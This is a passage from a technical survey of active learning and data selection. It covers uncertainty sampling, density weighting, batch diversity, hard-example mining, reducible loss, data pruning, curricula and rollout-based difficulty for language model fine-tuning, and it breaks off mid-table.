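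Realistic problems probably lie between these. For data spread evenly over a sphere in $k$ dimensions, with boundaries through the centre, *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) reports that θ is within a factor of four of $\pi\sqrt{k}$ when $r_0$ is small. For 100 dimensions, $\pi\sqrt{k}$ is about 31. The paper also reports that linear classifiers should eventually gain something from choosing examples whenever the data have a density, meaning that no single point or thin surface holds a noticeable share of the data.

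*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) gives a bound on the number of labels needed. If there is no noise and θ is bounded, the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of unlabelled examples. Noise adds a term proportional to that number, but the term is small if θ is small or if the best classifier makes few errors.

It also matters where the noise is. If the oracle in the line example errs on 10% of points everywhere, the program can query five neighbouring points instead of one and take the majority label, which is right 99% of the time. Binary search still works, but needs about five times as many queries. But if labels become more random closer to the threshold, binary search spends most of its queries where labels are least reliable. Where the correct label has a probability of only 51%, a majority vote needs nearly 7,000 labels to be right 95% of the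 time.

*Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2017) bounds the number of labels active learning needs under different noise conditions. If every label is more reliable than a coin toss by at least some fixed amount (the Massart condition), the number of labels grows as θ log n for n unlabelled examples, an exponential improvement on labelling them all. The milder Tsybakov condition allows some labels to be close to coin tosses but limits how common they are through a parameter α. The number of labels then grows as $n^{2/(\alpha+2)}$. This is the square root of n at α = 2 and n at α = 0, where the saving disappears. Under heavy noise with no such condition, active learning can at best cut the number of labels by a constant factor.

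These bounds don't cover uncertainty sampling with a neural network. Settles noted in 2009 that most of the positive results relied on algorithms too slow to use or on data spread almost uniformly. For the methods people use in practice, the evidence must come from experiments.

### Outliers, near copies and changes of model

Uncertainty sampling can waste labels on outliers. If an example lies exactly on the model's boundary but far from every other example in the pool, the program queries it because it is the most uncertain. Its label then helps the model classify only a region that contains almost nothing else. An example slightly off the boundary, in the middle of a large group, would have helped the model classify many neighbours.

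Density weighting multiplies each example's score by how typical the example is. In the version that Settles and Craven proposed, the program picks the example with the highest value of

$$\phi(x)\times\left(\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\mathrm{sim}\bigl(x,x^{(u)}\bigr)\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the score from any basic strategy, such as entropy. The term in brackets is the average similarity of $x$ to the $U$ examples in the pool, and β sets how much that similarity counts. Suppose the outlier has an entropy of 1.0 and an average similarity of 0.1, while the example in the group has 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 0, similarity has no effect and the method picks the outlier. With β = 1, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so the method picks the example in the group.

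Comparing every pair of examples is slow for a large pool, but the program can do it once and store the results. Zhang and colleagues mention a faster version that compares each example only with its nearest neighbours. Settles reports that several methods perform better with density weighting than without it. But density weighting also gives a low score to a rare kind of example that the model always gets wrong, because it is unlike most of the pool.

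Active learning can also fail when it selects many examples at once, as researchers usually do because retraining a large model after every label would take too long. Suppose the pool contains twenty slightly different versions of one ambiguous news story. They all have nearly the same high score, so a batch of the twenty top-scoring examples may consist entirely of them. Once the model has learned from the first label, the other nineteen add little. Querying one story at a time would have avoided this, because retraining after the first label would have lowered the scores of the rest. Settles concludes that random batches are generally better than batches of the top-scoring examples.

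Most remedies make the batch diverse. A greedy method adds one example at a time and penalises candidates that resemble those already in the batch. A clustering method groups the uncertain examples and takes one from each group. Other methods ignore uncertainty and try to cover the pool. The k-centre method, also called core-set selection, picks a set $S$ that minimises the distance from the worst-covered example to its nearest chosen one:

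$$\min_{S}\;\max_{i}\;\min_{j\in S}\;\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert,$$

where $z_i$ is the list of numbers that represents example $i$. Because only the worst-covered example counts, a single remote example can force the method to choose it. Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, describe this weakness and compare k-centre with facility location, which adds up how similar each example in the pool is to its nearest chosen one. An outlier then contributes one small term to a long sum. So a method that fixes redundancy can bring back the problem of outliers, depending on how it measures coverage.

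Active learning also makes the labelled set depend on the model that selected it. A classifier that counts words and a neural network that uses word order will be uncertain about different sentences. If the word counter selects the training set, the network gets neither the examples it is uncertain about nor a representative sample of the pool. This is a problem because labelled datasets often stay in use longer than the models that selected them, and because some people select with a small, fast model to save time and then train a large one. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Shelmanov and others in which performance fell only slightly when the selecting model was a distilled copy of the final one, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate it.

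### Experiments on text and images

Settles's survey already reported cases where active learning did worse than random selection. Schein and Ungar (2007) found that active learning with logistic regression sometimes needed more labels than random selection, even when the same type of model chose the examples and was trained on them. Guo and Schuurmans (2008) found that general strategies were often much worse than random selection when they chose examples in batches. Most published experiments still favoured active learning, but Settles warned that this might reflect publication bias, since researchers are less likely to publish a method that loses to random selection.

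Counting labels can also overstate how much work active learning saves. Uncertain examples are often ambiguous, and people may take longer to label them. Settles and colleagues measured real annotation times on four datasets and found that the times could vary a lot between examples. Strategies that ignored this variation might do no better than random selection. Dividing each example's score by its expected labelling time did not solve the problem when the task was to extract information from text. Most experiments, including those below, count labels instead of hours.

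Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested how reliable active learning is and whether the data it selects can be reused. They used four text classification datasets of 3,775 to 10,662 items, with tasks such as telling positive from negative film reviews. The models were a support vector machine (SVM), which works from word counts, and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. The query strategies were entropy, a committee of ten models, and BALD, which only works with the networks. Each run began with a random 2.5% of the pool. They compared accuracy when the labelled set reached 10% and 20% of the pool, averaging over ten runs.

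When the same model chose the data and trained on it, active learning beat random selection in 39 of 64 comparisons (60.9%). That result depended heavily on one dataset, which involved separating subjective from objective statements and where active learning won all 16 comparisons. On the other three datasets together, it won 23 of 48. At least one strategy beat random selection in 75% of the settings, but the winning strategy varied, and people starting a real project have to pick one in advance.

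Active learning did worse when one model chose the data and another trained on it, beating random sampling in only 37.5% of these comparisons. In one of the worst cases, a CNN trained on product reviews chosen by a committee of LSTMs reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 74.1% on the same number of random reviews. The CNN reached 74.9% on reviews chosen by a committee of CNNs, so the strategy itself wasn't the problem.

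Active learning did better at recognising names of people, places and organisations. It matched or beat random selection in every comparison, including those where the model changed, though usually by less than two points. This may be because many sentences contain no names, so random selection wastes labels on them, as it did on examples outside Lewis and Gale's rare categories.

Lowell and colleagues also point out that a team can only tell whether active learning is working by comparing it with a random sample of similar size. Labelling that sample uses up the labels that active learning was supposed to save. A small early comparison isn't a safe substitute, because a strategy that leads at first can fall behind later.

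Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, looked for the cause of a similar failure in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. They tried eight selection methods and five models on four datasets. Two datasets had 4,000 to 5,000 questions and only 20 possible answers, and the others had pools of about 400,000 and 900,000 questions. The starting set ranged from 5% to 50% of the pool, and each round added another 10%. No method reliably beat random selection, even with only 20 possible answers, so the large number of possible answers wasn't the explanation.

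One clue was that, in a run that started with half of the 400,000 questions already labelled, labelling the other half raised accuracy by only 2%. Karamcheti and colleagues then used the mapping technique from *Dataset Cartography*. They trained a model on the entire pool and recorded, for each question, the average probability it assigned to the correct answer during training and how much that probability varied. For 25–30% of the questions, the probability stayed low throughout, meaning the model never learned them.

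Wrong labels were too rare to explain this. Karamcheti and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen hard questions from each of the two large datasets, and all of them belonged to a few recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the picture, which these models could not do, or knowing facts the picture didn't show. Others required several steps of reasoning or were too vague, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects. Karamcheti and colleagues call such groups collective outliers. Density weighting wouldn't obviously remove them, because each question has many others like it.

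The selection methods chose questions that the model could not learn, each for a different reason. Uncertainty sampling chose them because the model's confidence on them stayed low, and BALD because predictions varied between dropout runs. Core-set selection chose them because they looked different from the labelled data, and kept choosing them because the model never learned to represent them well. All of these methods used many early labels on such questions, while random selection took them only in proportion to their share of the pool.

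To test this explanation, Karamcheti and colleagues removed the questions with the lowest product of average probability and variability, then reran the experiments. When they removed half of the pool, active learning needed two to three times fewer labels than random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25%, and smaller still at 10%. This is good evidence that the unlearnable questions caused the failure. Removing them this way isn't a practical remedy, though, because building the map requires labeling every question in the pool. Whether a question is learnable also depends on the model, so a model that can read text in pictures might learn from some of the questions that these models couldn't.

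### How much the settings matter

Experiments have given conflicting results on which strategy is best, and even on whether any is worth using. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from earlier benchmarks. In one 2013 study, random selection beat most strategies in 89% of experiments. A 2022 study of 69 datasets strongly recommended margin sampling. Another team repeated a large 2021 benchmark and got substantially different results, in which more than half of the strategies had no significant advantage over random selection.

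Gonsior and colleagues suspected that these contradictions came from the experimental settings, so they tested combinations of 92 datasets of 100 to 20,000 examples, 28 implementations of query strategies, three kinds of model and six batch sizes from 1 to 100. With five splits into training and test data and 20 starting sets per split, this made 4,636,800 combinations, which took about 3.6 million hours of processor time.

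Averaged over the whole grid, only margin sampling ranked above random selection. Least confidence, entropy and one version of query by committee came close behind. On most datasets, the strategies differed by less than 1%. No strategy did well everywhere, and some of the worst overall ranked high on particular datasets. Methods that spread their queries across the pool did much better on data where each class consists of several separate clusters. Uncertainty sampling can miss some of those clusters, as it missed a whole region in Cohn and colleagues' experiment.

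The ranking is somewhat harsh on complicated strategies. Gonsior and colleagues allowed five minutes per round, reasoning that annotators will wait about as long as a coffee break, and scored missing results as zero. A strategy that was accurate but slow, or whose code crashed, therefore ranked lower relative to random selection, which is fast and simple. That may be fair for someone choosing software, but it makes the ranking less useful for judging which examples are the most informative.

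The results depended surprisingly heavily on the code. Two versions of the QUIRE strategy from different software packages produced results with a correlation of only 44.5%. For two versions of random selection, the correlation was 78.5%, which gives an idea of how much results can vary by chance alone. Strategies from the same package often resembled each other more than they resembled the same strategy from another package. Lowell and colleagues similarly found that their early results differed from those of a comparable study, largely because they had started from a different set of word representations.

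To see how large a study must be, Gonsior and colleagues drew random subsets of their combinations and ranked the strategies on each subset. With fewer than about 2,000 combinations, the rankings often contradicted the ranking from the full grid. From about 4,000 onwards, the correlation with the full ranking was nearly always between 80% and 100%. Several of the earlier benchmarks they list had fewer than 1,000 combinations. Rankings from subsets limited to one batch size or one kind of model never matched the full ranking closely, whereas fixing the starting set or the train-test split made little difference. Large batches produced very different rankings from small ones. The rankings also depended on whether the researchers judged a strategy by its average accuracy over all rounds or only by its accuracy at the end.

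So a single experiment with one model and one batch size is weak evidence of how active learning will do elsewhere, whether it beats random sampling by a point or two or loses to it.

### Fine-tuning language models with few labels

Gonsior and colleagues tested small classifiers, which learn almost entirely from the labelled set. A language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, and its labels are full written answers, which take people much longer to write than a category label.

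Arabelly and colleagues studied this case with Llama-2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Their pool held 90,000 prompts from FLAN V2, a collection of tasks such as translation, summarisation and question answering. They hid the answers, scored the prompts with the original model, and chose 20,000, 30,000 or 45,000 in a single round. Then they revealed the answers and fine-tuned the model. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, averaged over three training runs. Training on all 90,000 prompts gave 48.9%.

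| Selection method | 20,000 prompts | 30,000 prompts | 45,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.7 | 46.3 | 47.9 |
| Mean entropy per token | 43.8 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
| Least confidence | 45.2 | 45.7 | 47.2 |
| Smallest margin at any token | 46.1 | 46.5 | 47.7 |
| k-centre | 45.8 | 46.5 | 47.7 |
| Equal numbers per task | 45.8 | 46.3 | 48.6 |
| More for low-confidence tasks | 47.9 | 48.3 | 48.5 |

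Mean entropy and least confidence did worse than random selection at every size, while smallest margin and k-centre were within half a point of it. Averaging entropy over a text had also done badly in Settles and Craven's experiments.

The method in the last row is Arabelly and colleagues' own. It uses the model's confidence to decide how many prompts to take from each task, and then picks prompts at random within the task. The model first writes an answer to every prompt, and its confidence in that answer is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tokens. If $\mathrm{conf}_t$ is the average confidence on task $t$, the task receives

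$$\alpha_t = \frac{C}{\mathrm{conf}_t}$$

prompts, but never fewer than five or more than it has. The constant $C$ makes the numbers add up to the budget. A task with an average confidence of 0.1 therefore gets four times as many prompts as one with 0.4. With 20,000 prompts, this method did as well as random selection with 45,000.

Choosing prompts at random within each task may be partly why the method works. One strange prompt hardly affects a task's average, so outliers can't attract many labels, and the minimum of five keeps every task represented. However, the confidence measure is flawed because a product of probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, confidence is 0.12 for a 20-token answer and about 0.00003 for a 100-token answer. Some of the extra prompts may therefore go to tasks with long answers, whether or not the model is bad at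 them.

The gain was also less clear on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where no method was consistently best. Random selection scored 38.4% with 20,000 prompts and 38.1% with 45,000, so more data didn't reliably help, and small differences between methods mean little. On Dolly, a second dataset of about 15,000 prompts written by people, the weighted method reached 39.7% on MMLU with 3,000 prompts, compared with 33.3% for random selection and 35.3% for the full pool of 13,500. The result above the full pool suggests that some of the remaining data did harm, so selection may have helped as much by leaving out bad examples as by finding informative ones.

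Choosing examples can also fail when they are placed in a prompt, where the model sees them but doesn't train on them. *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (Osman, Merrett and Middleton, 2026) scored candidate examples by simple statistics of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The paper tested roughly 1,000 candidates per task on three multiple-choice or true-or-false tasks and one set of mathematics problems. The correlation between an example's score and the model's accuracy with that example was never stronger than 0.33 and was often close to zero. Some examples made the model less accurate than it was with no example, and the scores did not reliably identify them.

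## Picking hard examples from data that is already labelled

Many training sets are fully labelled from the start. People may have labelled them already, or the data may contain its own labels, as when a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Choosing examples from these sets can save computation, though it saves no annotation work. Training on a large dataset may take weeks, and much of the data may be redundant.

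With known labels, a program can also score each example more directly, by its loss, and train on the examples that score highest. This catches confident mistakes that uncertainty sampling misses, such as the white dog labelled "cat". Scoring an example takes at most about a third as much compute as a full training step, because it doesn't require gradients.

### Online hard example mining

This approach has a long history in object detection, where a program finds and names the objects in a picture. Many detectors split the picture into candidate regions and classify each one as a type of object or as background. Background regions can outnumber objects by 70 to 1, and by as much as 100,000 to 1 in older detectors that slide a window across the picture. Most background regions show sky or grass and are trivially easy to classify.

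In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio dealt with this imbalance in a face detector by training it, collecting its false alarms on further images, adding those to the training set and training again. The technique became known as hard negative mining. It keeps the detector fixed during each search, which is too slow for a neural network that needs hundreds of thousands of small updates. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, got around this by searching within each update, since a single image already contains thousands of regions. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

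1. Take two images and compute the shared image features for each.
2. Run all the candidate regions, about 4,000 in total, through the rest of the network and compute the loss of each one.
3. Go through each image's regions from the highest loss down. Keep a region, discard any lower-loss region that overlaps it heavily, and stop when 64 are left.
4. Compute gradients for these 128 regions only, and update the network.

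Step 3 keeps the batch from filling up with near-identical examples from one difficult region, a problem that also affects batches of the most uncertain examples.

Mining raised mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, from 67.2 to 69.9 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark and from 19.7 to 22.6 on the harder COCO benchmark. The baseline was stronger than random selection because it reserved a quarter of each batch for objects and took background only from regions that partly overlapped an object. With a smaller network and without the overlap rule, the baseline scored 57.2 and mining scored 62.0.

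Because easy regions have a low loss and barely affect the gradient, Shrivastava and colleagues also tested training on far more regions instead of mining for hard ones. With 2,048 regions per update, this reached 68.7, which was 1.2 points below mining with 128. However, they compared the methods after equal numbers of updates, and an update with mining took 1.00 seconds instead of 0.57. The gains from mining were also uneven, with precision rising by 8.7 points for bottles and falling by 3.4 for aeroplanes.

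Object detection suits this method well because nearly all the examples are easy and relatively few labels are likely to be wrong. The labels are derived automatically from boxes that people have drawn around the objects, which limits the errors.

### Wrong labels and reducible loss

Loss-based selection works much worse when labels are unreliable. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.98 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog". With the correct label, the loss is 0.02. If an annotator labelled it "dog" by mistake, the loss is 4.6, higher than for almost any correctly labelled example. As the model improves, its losses on correctly labelled examples fall while those on mislabelled ones tend to rise. Mislabelled examples therefore collect at the top of the ranking, and training on them teaches the model to repeat the annotators' errors.

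*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) measured how wrong labels affect selection by loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers randomly changed about 10% of the labels and, at each step, trained on the 10% of candidates with the highest loss. Final accuracy was 28%, compared with 85% for random selection. This is a severe test, because the wrong labels alone could nearly fill every batch. With the original labels, selection by loss reached 90%, compared with 87% for random selection.

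But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, selection by loss reached only 42% accuracy with the original labels, against 54% for random selection, so added label noise can't be the whole explanation. Mindermann and colleagues also blame outliers, which have a high loss but rarely resemble anything in the test set. When they rebuilt the dataset so that 20 classes made up 80% of the images, selection by loss picked more images from the 80 rare classes than random selection did.

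Their remedy starts from the quantity that matters, the loss on held-out data that the model doesn't train on. The best candidate is the one that would lower this loss most. Measuring that directly would mean training on every candidate separately, which is also what makes expected error reduction so expensive. Bayes' rule provides a way round it, much as the symmetry of mutual information does for BALD. The amount by which a candidate's label would help to predict the held-out labels equals the amount by which the held-out labels would help to predict the candidate's. To estimate the second amount, a program needs only the current model and a model that has also learned from the held-out data. As a further shortcut, Mindermann and colleagues train a small separate model on the held-out data alone, once, and use the score

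$$L[y\mid x;\mathcal D_t]-L[y\mid x;\mathcal D_{\mathrm{ho}}].$$

The first term is the loss of the current model, trained on the data $\mathcal D_t$ seen so far. The second is the loss of the model trained on the held-out set $\mathcal D_{\mathrm{ho}}$, which they call the irreducible loss. The difference is the reducible loss. Three examples show how it works:

| Example | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
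|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy label | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Learnable | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Ranking by current loss puts the noisy example first. But the held-out model can't predict that label either, which suggests that there is nothing general to learn from it. For the learnable example, the current model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.14 and the held-out model gives it 0.74, so the label can be learned from other data of the same kind. Subtracting the held-out model's loss from the current model's loss separates what the current model has not yet learned from noise, as BALD does, but using the actual label.

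On the noisy version of CIFAR-10, this method reached 91%. Mindermann and colleagues also tested it on Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing pictures from the web, many of them wrongly labelled. It matched the best accuracy of random selection in 18 times fewer updates, averaged over several types of network, and ended about two points higher. Computation fell by a smaller factor, 2.7, because the program had to compute ten losses for every example it trained on. The held-out model was only 62% accurate, and all 40 training runs used the same one. Both terms of the score are necessary, because choosing examples by lowest held-out loss alone avoids noise but keeps returning to images that the model has already learned. That approach reached only 48% on Clothing-1M, against 72% for reducible loss.

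Reducible loss can also discard the confident mistakes that made loss attractive. If the held-out set has no white dogs either, the held-out model will also label the white dog "cat". The two losses then nearly cancel, so the white dog looks like noise. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might neglect rare groups, and suggest training the held-out model on data chosen to represent them fairly.

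### Data pruning

Online selection rescores examples as the model changes, whereas data pruning scores the whole dataset once, discards part of it and trains a new model on the rest. Test error usually falls slowly, as a power of the amount of data, and reducing it from 3% to 2% can take ten times as many examples. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) suspected that most of the extra examples were redundant, and asked which part of a dataset to keep.

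They first analysed a simple case in which a "teacher", a flat boundary through a space with many dimensions, labels random points and a "student" learns the boundary from them. Points close to the boundary are hard and points far from it are easy. When there were many points per dimension, keeping the hardest ones gave a much lower error than keeping the same number at random. With few points per dimension, keeping the hardest was worse than random, and it was better to keep the easiest.

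Easy points give a model the rough direction of the decision boundary, but it needs hard points to locate the boundary exactly. A model trained on only a few hard points can fit all of them with a boundary that is badly wrong elsewhere. Once the model has enough data to get the direction right, its remaining errors all lie near the boundary, so more easy points add almost nothing.

If the pruning becomes more severe as the dataset grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. This result parallels binary search on a line and also depends on strong assumptions. The scores must come from a model whose boundary is already almost exactly right. If the boundary is off by 10 degrees, pruning the dataset to less than 24% of its original size brings no further gain, even with unlimited data. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

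On CIFAR-10, neural networks also did better with hard images when the starting set was large and with easy images when it was small. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Sorscher and colleagues could discard 20% of the images with almost no loss of accuracy, but only with a few of the scores they compared. Selecting images by any of the scores also made the classes less balanced, which hurt accuracy until the researchers partly corrected the imbalance. A model already trained on a larger image collection did as well when fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 as on the whole set, perhaps because its earlier training had given it the rough distinctions that easy examples provide.

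A 20% saving on ImageNet is modest compared with the exponential gains the theory predicts. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based pruning generally fails when it keeps 30% of the data or less, and so can't beat the usual power law.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat extended the theory to imperfect labels in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025). In their simulations, keeping only hard examples beat keeping everything only when data was abundant and the labels were accurate. With little data or poor labels, it was best to discard nothing. They then had an image model label ImageNet pictures and choose which ones to keep for training a new model. Keeping the easy pictures worked better when the labelling model had learned from 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. The amount of data and the quality of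 the labels changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

### Curriculum learning

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) proposed training on easy examples first and gradually adding harder ones, as schools do. In its definition, each example's weight never falls during training, the mix of examples becomes steadily more varied, and every example has its full weight by the end. A curriculum therefore changes the order of the data but eventually includes all of it, unlike pruning, which permanently removes some.

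One of their experiments shows why hard examples might do harm. They drew points from two overlapping clouds and trained a linear classifier on 50 of them. Its error was 17.1% with randomly drawn points and 16.3% with only points on the correct side of the ideal boundary, close to the ideal boundary's own error of 15.9%. But the "difficult" points in this experiment were those whose labels contradict the ideal boundary, like mislabelled photographs, so the result doesn't apply to hard examples with reliable labels.

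A second experiment is better evidence that the order of training matters. A network had to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, and it did best when it spent the first half of its training on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network trained on both sets mixed together did worse, so the additional data wasn't the explanation. A network trained only on the simple shapes did badly.

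Bengio and colleagues also trained an early language model on five-word stretches of Wikipedia. The first pass used only stretches made up of the 5,000 most common words, and each later pass added another 5,000, up to 20,000. They then measured how high the model ranked the correct next word. The average logarithm of that rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it. If these are natural logarithms, the typical rank improved slightly, from about 17 to 16.

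They saw a connection with active learning and suggested that a learner could choose examples at the edge of its abilities, "neither too easy nor too hard". This would avoid the redundancy of easy examples and the noise of the hardest ones.

### Tests on language model data

A language model's training text is more like the web pictures of Clothing-1M than the carefully drawn boxes of object detection, because it is plentiful and some of the hardest text is garbled or wrong. Researchers usually measure a text's difficulty by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a token is a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

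*DataMan* (2025) compares models trained on text selected in different ways, measuring perplexity on test text, where lower is better. Random selection gave 10.75, the hardest text (highest perplexity) gave 11.34, and the easiest (lowest perplexity) gave 16.04. Hard text was much better than easy text, as Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts for abundant data, but worse than a random sample. The test covered the same seven sources as the training pool, which favours random selection, yet hard text gave better results than random selection on two of them, books and the question site Stack Exchange.

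Some developers remove both the easiest and the hardest examples. *SynthCoder* (2025), which trains models to complete code, discards the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity because the model has already learned them, and the 5% with the highest because more of them contain errors. Removing only the easy examples may be enough when the data is very redundant. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) removes sequences that a DNA model already predicts accurately, which cuts the data by 3% to 96% depending on the setting. It reports that a large fraction can be removed without harming later performance.

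A gentler approach keeps all the text but changes how much each part counts. Here researchers have had success in opposite directions. *DataFlex* (2026) describes work by Sow and colleagues in which samples with a higher loss received larger weights and training improved. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) does the reverse for whole domains, such as mathematics or general knowledge, and weights each one by roughly

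$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{loss}}},$$

so that a domain with four times the loss of another gets half its weight. On a mixture with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, this rule did about as well as a good fixed weighting that would otherwise take several trial runs to find.

These results need not conflict, because a high loss can have several causes. *DomainPilot* (2026) lists four: the text is new to the model, noisy, from a domain that is inherently hard to predict, or too short for a stable measurement. Only the first is a clear reason to train more on that text. *DomainPilot* also describes an earlier method, DoReMi, which gives more weight to domains where a small model's loss is well above a reference model's. This is similar to reducible loss, but applied to domains instead of single examples. Training the reference model brings the total computation to three times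 the usual amount.

Evidence on curricula for language models is mixed. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tests six measures of difficulty and five ways of ordering the data, and recommends an easy-to-hard warm-up before ordinary training. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to one billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, changing only the order of the text. They sorted it by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. In the smaller models, sorted text made training steadier than random order did, and reversing the verb ordering removed much of its advantage in accuracy. The differences in stability had narrowed by 410 million parameters. The sorting also changed when the models saw each source, with more computer code early and more web pages late under one ordering, so Elgaar and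 Amiri don't attribute the effects to difficulty alone. The leading models are far larger than any of these, so the narrowing gap is a reason to expect little from this kind of curriculum at scale.

The most striking claims for small, hard datasets come from fine-tuning. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues selected 1,000 difficult and varied problems with worked solutions from a pool of 59,000. A model fine-tuned on these 1,000 problems solved 56.7% of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 53.3% after training on the full pool and 16.5% before fine-tuning. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so the lead over the full pool is one question, and it is safer to conclude that the 1,000 selected problems did about as well as all 59,000.

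Dohmatob and colleagues compare this with results by Sun and colleagues on the hardest AIME questions, where more data clearly helped. Accuracy was 28.4% with 1,000 training examples, 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. They use their theory to explain the difference, arguing that the original model is already strong on typical questions, so a few hard examples are enough to refine it, but is weak on the hardest ones and needs much more data. This explanation is plausible, but their theory concerns the quality of whatever supplies the labels, and in these projects a larger model wrote the solutions. Size also wasn't the only difference between the datasets, which came from different collections. One with 114,000 examples did worse on the hardest questions than the one with 10,000.

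Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested how hard examples affect training on human or machine preferences. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. To rank the pairs by difficulty, they split the data in half, trained a model on each half and measured its loss on the other, and did this three times. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on only the easiest pairs. Using the easiest half of one large dataset, it raised win rates against a reference model's answers by 9–16% compared with ordinary DPO. Most of the gain came from leaving out hard pairs, since training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easy to hard.

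Gao and colleagues' score is essentially Mindermann and colleagues' irreducible loss, which did badly when used alone on images. One likely reason it worked better for Gao and colleagues is that they went through the data only once, so they didn't keep returning to pairs the model had already learned.

The hard pairs might have hurt performance because their labels were reversed. To check, Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This rules out most of those labels having been reversed. But if a third of them were, swapping them all would have created more errors than it fixed, so wrong labels could still account for part of the harm.

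Gao and colleagues argue instead that the hard pairs exceed what the model can learn, and they have some direct evidence. They trained three sizes of the same model on increasing shares of the data, starting with the easiest pairs. The best share rose from 64% for the model with three billion parameters to 81% for the one with 14 billion. A dataset pruned to suit the smaller model would therefore leave out examples that the larger one could still learn from.

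## Judging difficulty from a language model's own answers

Loss depends on the probability a model gives to one particular correct output. That works for a picture label or a passage of Wikipedia, but a mathematics problem has many correct solutions, and the model only has to produce one. For prompts like these, researchers usually let the model try several times and count the successes.

### From class probabilities to success rates

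A spam classifier outputs a probability for each of its two labels, so the probability of the correct label can be read directly. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so any one long solution has a tiny probability, even if it is correct. Many other texts reach the same final answer with reordered steps or different wording. The chance of a correct answer is the sum of the probabilities of all such texts, which are too many to list. Entropy over texts is misleading for the same reason. A model that always answers 18 to a math problem, but words its reasoning differently each time, has high entropy even though it has no uncertainty about the answer.

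Sampling avoids the sum. The program draws $K$ rollouts, checks each one, and estimates the success rate $p$ as

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (Researchers estimate the harmful rate in the same way.) The standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. For a prompt with a true rate of 0.5, that is 0.22 with five rollouts, 0.18 with eight and 0.09 with 32. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

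The hardest prompts are difficult to identify with few rollouts. Pikus and colleagues used five per problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, it has a one-in-three chance of failing all five attempts, and a score of zero out of five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 45% (at the usual 95% level). Picking the lowest scores also favours prompts on which the model was merely unlucky, so some of the "hardest" prompts selected are of middling difficulty.

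The success rate also depends on the model and its settings. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) grouped problems by whether a model never, sometimes or always solved them, and found that changing only the model moved 32.3% of them to a different group. Raising the maximum answer length for the model gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports a similar effect in puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links), where the model often ran out of tokens on larger graphs before giving a readable answer. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the token limit was too low.

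### Prompts that give no learning signal

Under GRPO, the success rate also determines whether a prompt can contribute to training. Pikus and colleagues use a version that only subtracts the group's average reward, $\bar r$, from each rollout's reward. The usual version also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)+\epsilon}.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If all the rollouts are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and every $A_i$ is zero. The prompt then has no effect on the model, apart from a separate penalty that many versions use to keep the model close to its starting point. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains both correct and wrong answers:

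$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}.$$

The table shows this chance for groups of eight, next to the entropy of a two-way classifier that gives one label probability $p$.

| $p$ | Chance of a mixed group of 8 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
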